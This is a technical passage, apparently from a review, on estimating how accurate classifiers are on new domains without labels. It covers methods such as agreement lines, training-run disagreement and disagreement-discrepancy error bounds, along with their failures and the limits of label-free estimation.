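Among questions with the same right answer, an error by one classifier doesn't change the probability of an error by the other. Advisers who never spoke to each other, or algorithms built on different principles, might come close to meeting this condition.

Three such classifiers are enough to work out how accurate each one is. To keep the algebra short, suppose classifier $i$ has the same accuracy $p_i$ whether the right answer is yes or no. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$, which rearranges to

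$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Three classifiers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. The first accuracy, for instance, comes from

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

If the pairs of models agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) handle the general two-answer case, where a classifier may be more accurate when one answer is correct than when the other is. They use the covariances between classifiers, which factor into products in the same way, and a three-way version of the covariance.

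The equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every classifier's answers would leave their agreement rates unchanged. Platanios and colleagues rule it out by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance. They also use contradictions between categories as evidence of error. Their classifiers sorted noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal", and nothing is both. If the city classifiers all accept a phrase and the animal classifiers all do too, some of them are wrong, even though the classifiers for each category agree. On four datasets, their accuracy estimates came within a few percentage points of the true values.

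Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a tenth of the questions are trick questions that all three classifiers get wrong, while on the rest they are independent and 90%, 80% and 70% accurate as before. The best classifier's true accuracy falls to 81%. But the trick questions raise the agreement rates to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the formula estimates that classifier's accuracy at 90.4% because it counts the shared errors as correct answers.

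Language models do share errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. For two models that wrongly accept false statements at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, with correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the share of false statements that both accept is

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

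The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25. At that correlation, two models that each accept 10% of false statements would both accept 3.25% of them, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that estimators that assume independent errors fail precisely when models share errors.

### Two training runs of the same network

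Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that when two networks had the same architecture and training data, their disagreement rate was close to the error rate of each network. If each network has an error rate of $\epsilon$, their disagreement rate could be anything from 0, when all their errors coincide, to $2\epsilon$, when none do. The result is surprising because networks this similar might be expected to make nearly the same errors and so disagree far less often than they err, which would make them a poor pair for estimating accuracy.

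Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each is wrong, but training them this way takes extra labelled data. Jiang and colleagues trained both networks on the same images and changed only the random starting weights or the order of the images. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. When the training images also differed, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. Networks trained on the same images had somewhat more errors in common, and their disagreement understated the error rate by three points. Disagreement also followed small changes in test error as Jiang and colleagues varied the networks' width, depth and batch size.

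Those test images came from the source domain. To test new domains, Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate, except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

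Jiang and colleagues proved that the match follows from a kind of calibration, which applies to the whole collection of networks that a training procedure could produce. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of training runs that would answer $k$ to input $x$. The collection, or *ensemble*, is calibrated on a domain if

$$\Pr[y = k \mid \tilde h_k(x) = q] = q \quad \text{for every answer } k \text{ and every } q \in [0,1],$$

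so that when 80% of runs answer "yes", "yes" is right 80% of the time.

The proof is short when there are only two possible answers. On inputs where 80% of runs answer "yes" and 20% answer "no", two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, "yes" is right for 80% of these inputs, where a random run errs with probability 0.2, and "no" is right for the other 20%, where a random run errs with probability 0.8. The overall error rate on these inputs is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8. For any share $q$ of runs answering "yes", both rates equal $2q(1-q)$, so they are also equal over the whole domain. The rates match because the right answer in a calibrated ensemble behaves like the answer of one more training run.

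For average disagreement to equal average error, it is enough that the ensemble is calibrated when all the answers are pooled, even if it isn't calibrated for each answer separately. If the pooled calibration is only approximate, the average gap between disagreement and error is at most the pooled calibration error. This bound is loose. For the CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their starting weights, the bound was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0.

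### The objection that the condition needs labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The ensemble has to be calibrated on the new domain, but measuring calibration there requires labels, and a user who had those labels could compute the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the objection.

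An ensemble calibrated on the source domain may not stay calibrated elsewhere. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their calibration on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On each dataset, they started with the images on which the networks agreed most and gradually added images with more disagreement. Three measures of calibration error rose as disagreement grew, even on CIFAR-10, and all three were worse on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. Calibration is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where a user most needs the accuracy estimate.

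Kirsch and Gal also simplified the mathematics, and their version shows how much independent evidence two training runs provide. The expected disagreement rate equals

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k \tilde h_k(x)^2\Big],$$

which is the error rate that the ensemble would have if its own vote shares were the true probabilities. A single network could supply the same kind of estimate by drawing two random answers from its softmax probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Disagreement between runs of one training procedure is thus a close relative of average confidence and can fail for the same reason. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* goes further and lists agreement among the methods that take all their evidence from the model under test. That is too strong when the other models are really different, but it is a fair description of two runs that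 learned the same shortcuts from the same data.

Kirsch and Gal object to the theory behind this method more than to the observation that disagreement tracks error. As calibration worsened in their experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, up to a constant offset. They concluded that calibration doesn't explain why disagreement estimates error as well as it does.

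*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods of estimating accuracy on 1,444 models and 29 new domains. It measured how well each method's scores ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation. Calibration was poor on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and much worse on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from new experimental batches. The agreement method still had a rank correlation of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, and a higher one, 0.979, on RxRx1 despite the worse calibration.

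Ranking is easier than estimating accuracy, since the ranking would still be perfect if every estimate were 20 points too high. The method that Yu and colleagues tested uses agreement to estimate how accuracy on one domain translates into accuracy on another, rather than equating disagreement with error.

### Accuracy on the line

The relationship between a model's accuracy on the source domain and its accuracy on a new one is often surprisingly regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy on a new domain against accuracy on the source domain for more than 3,000 models. For many pairs of domains, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered by the same procedure as ImageNet, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models ($R^2 = 0.996$). On FMoW, the satellite images from later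 years, it accounted for 98.4% among 162 models. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests as well as neural networks. Training a network for longer, or on more data, moved it along the line.

The lines are straightest after a *probit transform*, which replaces an accuracy $A$ with $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a sloping straight line on the ordinary scale eventually has to stop. The transform stretches both ends of the scale without limit, so the line can continue.

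Some domains have no usable line relating accuracy on the source data to accuracy on the new data. In Camelyon17, models classify microscope images of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain tumour, and the new domain is a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the line can even slope downwards when the training data is noisy and has irrelevant features.

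Researchers can only partly explain why lines appear. Miller and colleagues analysed a simple model with normally distributed data, in which a line should appear if the shift leaves the covariance of the inputs unchanged apart from its overall scale. Consistent with this, adding random noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images produced a tighter line than adding noise with a different covariance. Mania and Sra derived a line from a different premise, that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. In their account, the line arises because models tend to fail on the same inputs, which is close to the opposite of the independent errors that the older methods required.

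A user who knew the line could read off any model's accuracy on the new domain from its source accuracy, but plotting the points requires labels from the new domain.

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a substitute for those labels. They took pairs of neural networks and plotted how often each pair agreed on the new domain against how often it agreed on the source domain. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

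$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(h)) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}(h)) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{new}}(h,h')) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{source}}(h,h')) + b$$

Here $\text{Acc}(h)$ is the accuracy of network $h$, and $\text{Agr}(h,h')$ is the share of inputs to which $h$ and $h'$ give the same answer. The second line, the *agreement line*, requires no labels. The networks could have different architectures, and agreement did not have to equal accuracy on either domain (for most pairs it did not).

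Baek and colleagues turned this into a procedure called ALine-S:

1. Collect several networks trained on the source domain, including the one of interest.
2. For every pair, compute the agreement rate on the source inputs and on the new inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to both rates and fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares.
4. Transform the source accuracy of the network of interest, multiply by $a$, add $b$ and transform back.

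The model in the running example has a source accuracy of 90%. Suppose it is one of several networks whose agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.25. Its transformed source accuracy is $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, and 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.25 = 0.78. Since $\Phi(0.78)$ is about 0.78, the estimated accuracy on the new domain is 78%. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence of this part of the scale.)

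ALine-S uses the agreement rates only to fit the line and then ignores how far each pair lies from it. A second procedure, ALine-D, keeps that information. Subtracting the agreement equation from the accuracy equation, averaged over two networks, removes $b$ and leaves

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(h'))\big] = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{new}}(h,h')) + a\Big(\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{source}}(h'))\big] - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{source}}(h,h'))\Big).$$

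The user can compute every term on the right-hand side. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the networks' accuracies on the new domain. With $n$ networks there are $n(n-1)/2$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so the procedure needs at least three networks. With more than three, it finds the least-squares solution.

Suppose two networks each have 90% source accuracy and agree on 88% of source inputs and 76% of new ones. The line from the example predicts only 75.5% agreement on the new inputs. ALine-S ignores the extra half point and estimates 78.1% accuracy for both networks. In ALine-D, this pair's equation gives an average accuracy of 78.6%, so the higher agreement raises the estimate. This increase is reasonable if the networks agree because they are right, but not if they make the same errors.

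### How accurate the estimates were

Baek and colleagues tested the pattern on more than 20 benchmarks with hundreds of networks, nearly all image classifiers from 2022 or earlier. The table gives the fit of the agreement line and the average estimation error in percentage points. The errors in the last column come from using the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate. The work on two training runs would suggest this estimate, but many of the pairs here had different architectures. iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras in new places, and CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 test set.

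| New domain | $R^2$ of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

Fitting a line makes accuracy estimates from agreement much better. On FMoW, the raw agreement rate was off by 9 points, while a line fitted to the same agreement counts was off by 1.3. The advantage over ATC is small wherever the line fits well, and ATC was better on ImageNetV2 and needs only one model. ATC's errors were concentrated among networks with low accuracy, while ALine-D did about equally well on good and bad ones, so the averages partly reflect how many weak networks the collection contained. A user with one strong model might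 see little difference between the two methods.

ALine-D did much better than ATC on the two domains without a good line, and Baek and colleagues could not explain why. But its average error of about 5 points is as large as the whole error budget in the running example, and on iWildCam plain average confidence did slightly better, with an average error of 4.46 points.

Although these collections are large, fewer than 15 networks were enough in most tests. Baek and colleagues also tried using copies of a single network, saved at intervals during training, as the collection. The estimates of the copies' accuracy were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. This approach would suit a developer who trains the model, but not a customer who only has access to the finished one.

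The agreement line usually had a different slope from the accuracy line for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models that aren't neural networks, and nobody knows why neural networks are different. Almost all the evidence also comes from classification. The exception is a test by Baek and colleagues, who took 99 question-answering models trained on SQuAD and tested them on questions about Amazon product reviews. They replaced accuracy with F1, which measures the word overlap between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and got an agreement line with an $R^2$ of 0.94 and an average estimation error of 0.028. Researchers have since looked for agreement lines among fine-tuned language models.

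In the broader comparison by Yu and colleagues, agreement was among the best methods but had little advantage over ATC. Its rank correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 domains, compared with 19 for ATC. Agreement failed badly on Camelyon17, where the correlation was −0.637 and the networks it ranked highest tended to be the worst. It also failed on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays (−0.530), and had almost no ranking ability on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces (0.162). For CelebA, Yu and colleagues trained hair-colour classifiers on data in which most blond people were women, then tested them on blond men. The classifiers had learned to use sex as a shortcut and were confidently wrong about these men. Networks that share such a shortcut agree with each other even when they are wrong, so their agreement can be mistaken for evidence of accuracy.

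### Checking the line without labels

A user of ALine could have anticipated the failure on Camelyon17, because the agreement rates there were widely scattered, with an $R^2$ of only 0.226, and the user can see that scatter without labels. Baek and colleagues propose this as a check. If the agreement rates fall on a line, the accuracies probably do too, and the estimate is useful. If they don't, the user should not trust it. On their main benchmarks, the linear fits for agreement and accuracy were either both good or both poor. They describe the relation as gradual, with the slopes and intercepts of the two lines matching more closely as the fit improves. They called an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 strong and one of at most 0.75 weak, but chose those limits only to describe their own results.

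This is an advantage over the confidence-based methods. ATC was off by about 12 points on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and nothing in its output distinguished those estimates from the accurate one on FMoW. A user who checked the agreement line would have rejected both. The same check could also warn ATC users that a new domain is difficult, although Baek and colleagues did not test it for this.

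Agreement can fit a line well even when accuracy follows a different one, as happened on CIFAR-10.2. Both lines fit almost perfectly there, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for accuracy and 0.996 for agreement. But the accuracy line had a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. Baek and colleagues compared the slopes over 1,000 random subsets of ten networks, and CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of the six well-fitting domains where the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

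For a network with a source accuracy of 90%, the accuracy line gives 75.7% on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line gives 80.2%. The estimate is 4.5 points too high, and overestimating is the dangerous error when choosing a cutoff. It is also a *silent failure*, a wrong estimate that no available check on unlabeled data can detect. Baek and colleagues could detect the difference in slopes only because they had labels for CIFAR-10.2, and a user without them would have seen a nearly perfect line.

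## Bounding the error instead of estimating it

Averages over many datasets can hide large errors like the one on CIFAR-10.2. A method that is off by 2 points on nine domains and by 20 on the tenth has an average estimation error of 3.8 points, but a user whose questions come from the tenth domain gets the 20-point error.

The estimates that miss also tend to be too high, which is the more dangerous direction. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested ATC on a wide range of image shifts and found that it overestimated accuracy on 70% of them, by 8.4 points on average. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. They propose instead a cautious upper bound on the error rate, meant to hold on each new domain separately.

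### Disagreement discrepancy

Let $f$ be the model and $g$ any other function that assigns an answer to every input. Their *disagreement discrepancy* is how much more often they disagree on the new domain $q$ than on the source domain $p$:

$$\Delta(f,g) = \Pr_{x \sim q}[f(x) \ne g(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim p}[f(x) \ne g(x)]$$

Now let $g$ be $y^*$, the function that gives the right answer to every input. To disagree with $y^*$ is to be wrong, so $\Delta(f,y^*)$ is the new error rate minus the source error rate. Therefore

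$$\text{Err}_q(f) = \text{Err}_p(f) + \Delta(f, y^*).$$

The identity is exact, but computing $\Delta(f,y^*)$ requires labels from the new domain. Rosenfeld and Garg look for a number they can compute without those labels that is probably at least as large as $\Delta(f,y^*)$.

Using one $y^*$ for both domains assumes there is no concept shift. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, derive a version of the bound that allows the correct labels to differ between domains. It adds a term $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the permitted class achieves on the two domains. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires labels from the new domain, so in practice they set it to zero.

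### The critic and the assumption behind it

The computable number comes from a second classifier, the *critic*, which is trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic's answers represent a possible set of correct labels under which the model would be wrong as often as possible on the new inputs.

In a simple example, a model uses a straight line to separate circles from squares on a page, and a cluster of new, unlabelled points lies off to one side. The line can tilt a little without misplacing any circle or square, but tilting may move it across some of the new points. If it can cross half of them, the model might be wrong about half. If no such tilt reaches them, the model is probably right. Older bounds, which Ben-David and colleagues developed from 2006, cover every classifier in a class at once and depend on how well classifiers can tell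 the two domains apart. A line can perfectly separate the old points from the new ones in this example, so those bounds would allow an error rate of 100%.

A critic with no restrictions could copy the model on the source inputs and contradict it everywhere else, which would also give 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear functions of the network's internal features or of its logits. The bound then rests on one assumption about the trained critic $g$:

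$$\Delta(f,y^*) \le \Delta(f,g)$$

That is, moving to the new domain raises the model's error rate by no more than it raises the critic's disagreement with the model. The argument for this is that the critic is trained to contradict the model, while the right answers are not chosen that way. If the right answers were the worst case, the model would score 0% on the new domain, which rarely happens. The right answers need not be linear, as long as some linear critic's disagreement with the model rises at least as much as the model's error rate.

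Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. It therefore isn't independent evidence that the bound holds. But it is easier to reason about than calibration on the new domain. Some assumption is also unavoidable, because Garg and colleagues proved that source labels and new inputs alone do not determine the error rate on the new domain.

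### The bound in numbers

After training the critic, the user counts errors and disagreements on $n_p$ source inputs and $n_q$ new inputs that played no part in the training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Err}_q(f) \;\le\; \widehat{\text{Err}}_p(f) + \widehat{\Delta}(f,g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_p + 4n_q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_p\,n_q}},$$

where hats mark the counted rates. The last term allows for sampling luck and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. The 4 appears because a source input enters both the error count and the disagreement count, so it can move the total twice as far as a new input can.

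The model in the running example is wrong on 10% of source questions. Suppose a critic contradicts it on 4% of source questions and 19% of new ones, a discrepancy of 15 points. With 1,000 questions from each domain and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is 10.7 points. The error bound is then 10 + 15 + 10.7 = 35.7%, so the guaranteed accuracy is only 64.3%, if the assumption holds. The confidence-based estimates of accuracy on the same domain ranged from 79% to 86%.

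More data would help, mostly if it were labelled source data. Unlimited new questions would reduce the sampling term only from 10.7 points to 9.6. Getting the sampling term alone below the 5% error budget takes about 4,600 questions from each domain, and 10,000 from each reduce it to 3.4 points. The bound also covers all of the model's answers, so a user who wants to set a cutoff still has to adapt the bound to the questions the model answers under that cutoff.

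### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including the four *BREEDS* datasets, satellite images, tumour slides, corrupted CIFAR images, and collections where the style of picture changes in the new domain, such as from photographs to sketches. Some networks learned from source data alone, and others also used unlabelled images from the new domain. For each case, the researchers trained critics from several starting points and kept the one with the largest discrepancy on held-back data.

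The table leaves out one family of training methods, which the next subsection covers. All figures except those in the third column are in percentage points. Confidence optimal transport, a method from Lu and colleagues, compares the softmax outputs on the new domain with the mix of labels on the source domain.

| Method | Average estimation error | Shifts on which accuracy was not overestimated | Average overestimate on the rest |
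|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

The bound from logits failed about as often as $\delta = 0.01$ permits, and by a negligible amount, but its average gap was 15 points, more than twice ATC's. Critics that work on the full features can disagree with the model in more ways, so their bound never failed but was too loose to be much use.

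The last row is less reassuring. On nearly a quarter of the shifts, the bound held only because of the sampling term. Some of those cases may be due to chance, since a few test sets had as few as 68 images. But if the assumption was false in others, a larger sample would shrink the sampling term and the bound would no longer hold.

A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract a safety margin from an ordinary estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, choosing the margin on all datasets but one and testing it on the one left out. With a margin meant to be safe on 95% of shifts, ATC was safe on 94.4% and had the same average error as the critic, 15 points. But where it failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points, compared with 0.1 for the critic. The critic's advantage over a well-chosen margin is therefore mostly in the rare bad cases that a cautious user wants to avoid.

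The researchers also used the true labels to check the assumption directly. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, they were practically certain that it held for 56% using features and for 26% using logits. The remaining cases were too close to settle.

### Networks trained to hide the shift

Some training methods are meant to make a network robust by making its internal features similar across the two domains. DANN and CDAN, for example, train a discriminator to predict from these features which domain an input came from, and penalize the network when the discriminator is right.

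Training a model until no discriminator can tell the two domains apart undermines the bound, because it also removes critics with large discrepancies, whether or not the model has become more accurate. Such a critic is itself a good discriminator, since an input on which it disagrees with the model is probably from the new domain. On an equal mix of the two domains, guessing the domain this way is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$, so a discrepancy of 0.6 gives 80% accuracy.

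For these networks, the bound from logits held on only 75% of shifts, and when it failed, it overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average. ATC avoided overestimating accuracy on just 18% of shifts. The bound from critics on the full features still held on every shift. The user doesn't need labels to anticipate this problem with the logit bound, but does need to know how the developer trained the network.

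### A score for the critic's training

A smaller set of features gives a tighter bound but can leave the critic too weak to match the true rise in error. Rosenfeld and Garg looked for a sign of this during training by giving critics fewer and fewer principal components, the directions along which the features vary most. Critics with enough components quickly reached their highest agreement with the model on source data, while those with too few got there slowly and unevenly.

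Their *validity score* captures part of this pattern. Let $a_i$ be the critic's agreement with the model on source data after the $i$-th pass through the training data, and let $m$ be the pass with the highest agreement. The score is

$$\frac{a_m}{a_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} |a_i - a_{i-1}|}.$$

If agreement goes from 60% to 90% to 95%, the score is 1. If it goes from 60% to 80%, back to 65%, and then up to 90%, the score is 0.75. A slow climb that never reverses also scores 1, so the formula detects reversals but not slowness.

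The score rose roughly in line with the gap between the bound and the true error, and low scores were associated with bounds that failed. A user can therefore keep removing components to tighten the bound and stop when the score gets too low, but they need labelled domains to determine which scores are too low. Rosenfeld and Garg say the formula was the first one they tried and expect that others could improve on it.

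The score measures the critic's performance without using the correct answers to the new questions. If those answers all changed, the critic's training, its score and the resulting bound would stay exactly the same.

### Where the two domains overlap

Mishra and Liu think the critic is often more pessimistic than necessary. When an input could plausibly come from either domain, training rewards the critic both for agreeing with the model and for disagreeing with it. They train another classifier to distinguish the domains, and they reduce the reward for disagreement on inputs from the new domain that look like source inputs.

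In their rerun of the image tests, this cut the average gap between bound and truth from 15.3 points to 11.9. But the bound held on only 93.4% of shifts, down from 98.9%, so it failed more than six times as often as $\delta$ allows. They also ran the first test on text, with a BERT-based classifier that flags toxic online comments. The new domain was comments that mention Black people, where true accuracy was about 65%. The original method gave a lower bound of 58%, and the new one gave 63%.

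The tighter bound needs the extra assumption that, within the overlap, the model errs no more often on the new domain than on the source domain. This assumption would fail for the school in the earlier example, because the harder chemistry questions make up more of the overlap there.

### A flaw in how critics learn

The bound is reliable only if the critic is trained well. Suppose the best possible critic in the running example would reach a discrepancy of 15 points, but a poorly trained one reaches only 5. The bound then falls from 35.7% to 25.7%, which looks like an improvement. This makes poor training harder to notice here than in most of machine learning, where it produces visibly bad results.

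Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the usual training can go wrong in this way even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Counting disagreements gives no gradient to follow, so researchers train the critic on smooth substitutes. If $y$ is the model's answer, $z_k$ the critic's logit for answer $k$, and $K$ the number of classes, Rosenfeld and Garg use the following losses, up to constant factors:

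$$\text{source inputs: } -\log \text{softmax}(z)_y \qquad \text{new inputs: } \log\Big(1 + e^{\,z_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne y} z_k}\Big)$$

To maximize the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the model on every input that is more common in the new domain, where $q(x) > p(x)$. When the critic's logits are all equal, the slope of the first loss pushes it toward the model's answer with strength $p(x)(1 - 1/K)$, and the slope of the second pushes it away with strength $q(x)/2$. With ten classes, these strengths are $0.9\,p(x)$ and $0.5\,q(x)$, so the critic disagrees only on inputs at least 1.8 times as common in the new domain. It wrongly agrees on inputs between 1 and 1.8 times as common. With two classes, both factors are $1/2$, so the critic disagrees exactly where $q(x) > p(x)$, as it should.

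Marchant and colleagues replace the second loss with

$$-\log\big(1 - \text{softmax}(z)_y\big),$$

which mirrors the first. The best critic then gives the model's answer a probability of $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is below one half exactly when $q(x) > p(x)$. They present a proof that this loss always leads to the largest discrepancy, but the proof has a gap. It treats a probability below one half as disagreement, and with more than two classes that doesn't follow. A critic can give the model's answer 40% and each of nine others less than 7%, and its top answer is still the model's.

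The case for the new loss therefore rests on experiments, which have given mixed results. Its formula is algebraically the same as one that Pagliardini and colleagues had already used. Rosenfeld and Garg tested that formula in 2023 and found slightly smaller discrepancies on average than with their own. When Marchant and colleagues reran the image tests on 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. On the networks trained with DANN and CDAN, the bound failed 13 times with the old loss and 6 times with the new one. With either loss, the bound failed more often than guaranteed when $\delta$ was small.

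They also tested deliberate attacks, in which an attacker makes barely visible changes to some of the new images so that the model errs while the critic keeps agreeing with it. The argument for the assumption fails here because someone is choosing the inputs to fool the model. The table shows percentage error rates from single runs, so individual rows are only illustrative.

| New domain | True error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss | True error, half of images attacked | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
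|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, altered colour saturation | 8.8 | 15.4 | 37.6 | 29.0 | 14.3 | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10, pixelated | 32.0 | 47.9 | 76.9 | 48.9 | 43.9 | 65.3 |
| Satellite images, 2013 to 2015 | 41.5 | 71.2 | 88.3 | 68.6 | 67.2 | 90.7 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 69.5 | 84.9 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Entity-13, new subpopulations | 46.5 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 69.7 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
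| OfficeHome, product photos to art | 45.7 | 100 | 100 | 62.1 | 100 | 100 |

Under attack, the true error rises sharply but the bounds barely change. The bound is below the true error in five of the six attacked rows with the old loss, and in two with the new loss. On Entity-13, the new loss gives a bound below the true error even without an attack, while the old loss does not.

The new loss makes the bound safer but much less precise. Across the 17 new domains without attacks, it gave an uninformative bound of 100% on seven, compared with three for the old loss. On the images with altered saturation, the model was wrong 8.8% of the time and the bound was 37.6%. With a bound this loose, a user can identify a bad domain but can rarely confirm that a good one is safe. A user who values safety can train critics with both losses and keep the larger discrepancy, as Rosenfeld and Garg suggest,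 as long as separate data remain for the final count.

With very few inputs, a critic is more useful as an alarm than for bounding the error. Ten new inputs make the sampling term at least 48 points at $\delta = 0.01$, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Ginsberg and colleagues (2023) instead test whether a critic disagrees with the model more on new inputs than it would on fresh source inputs. Marchant and colleagues applied this test to heart-disease records with five levels of severity. They scored how well it separated shifted from unshifted samples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With ten records, the new loss raised the score from 0.82 to 0.91. Such an alarm can warn a user that the old cutoff may no longer be reliable, but it doesn't provide an error rate for setting a new one.

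## The case that labels or a stated assumption are unavoidable

Confidence scores, agreement rates and trained critics all rely on graded answers from the source domain and ungraded questions from the new one. These data alone cannot determine how many of the new answers are wrong. Researchers who stress this limit hold that every estimate depends on an assumption about how the domain changed. They don't call the estimates useless, but they hold that a user who cannot defend the assumption needs labels.

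### Two worlds with the same data

At a cutoff of 0.8, the model in the running example answers 550 of the new questions. Suppose that 20 of those answers are wrong in one world, and that 120 are wrong in another because 100 more of the questions have different right answers there. The questions and the graded source answers are the same in both worlds, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. A second model trained on the source domain agrees with it equally often, and a critic's output is the same.

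Any estimate computed from these data is the same in both worlds. The true error rates are 3.6% and 21.8%, so the estimate must be off by at least 9.1 percentage points in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled questions doesn't help, because the two worlds can share those as well. With no limit on the shift, the model could be right on every question or on none, so the only label-free rule guaranteed to stay within the error budget is to abstain on everything.

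Garg and colleagues proved a sharper version. Suppose the right answer is always 0 or 1, and an assumption leaves two possible worlds, $q$ and $q'$, with the same inputs but different probabilities of each answer being right on some of them. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever 1 is likelier under $q$ than under $q'$, and answers 1 wherever it is less likely. The classifier errs more often under $q$ on all those inputs, so its error rate differs between the two worlds even though the data are the same. An estimator that works for every classifier therefore needs an assumption strong enough to determine $q(y \mid x)$ completely, which would also determine the best possible predictor.

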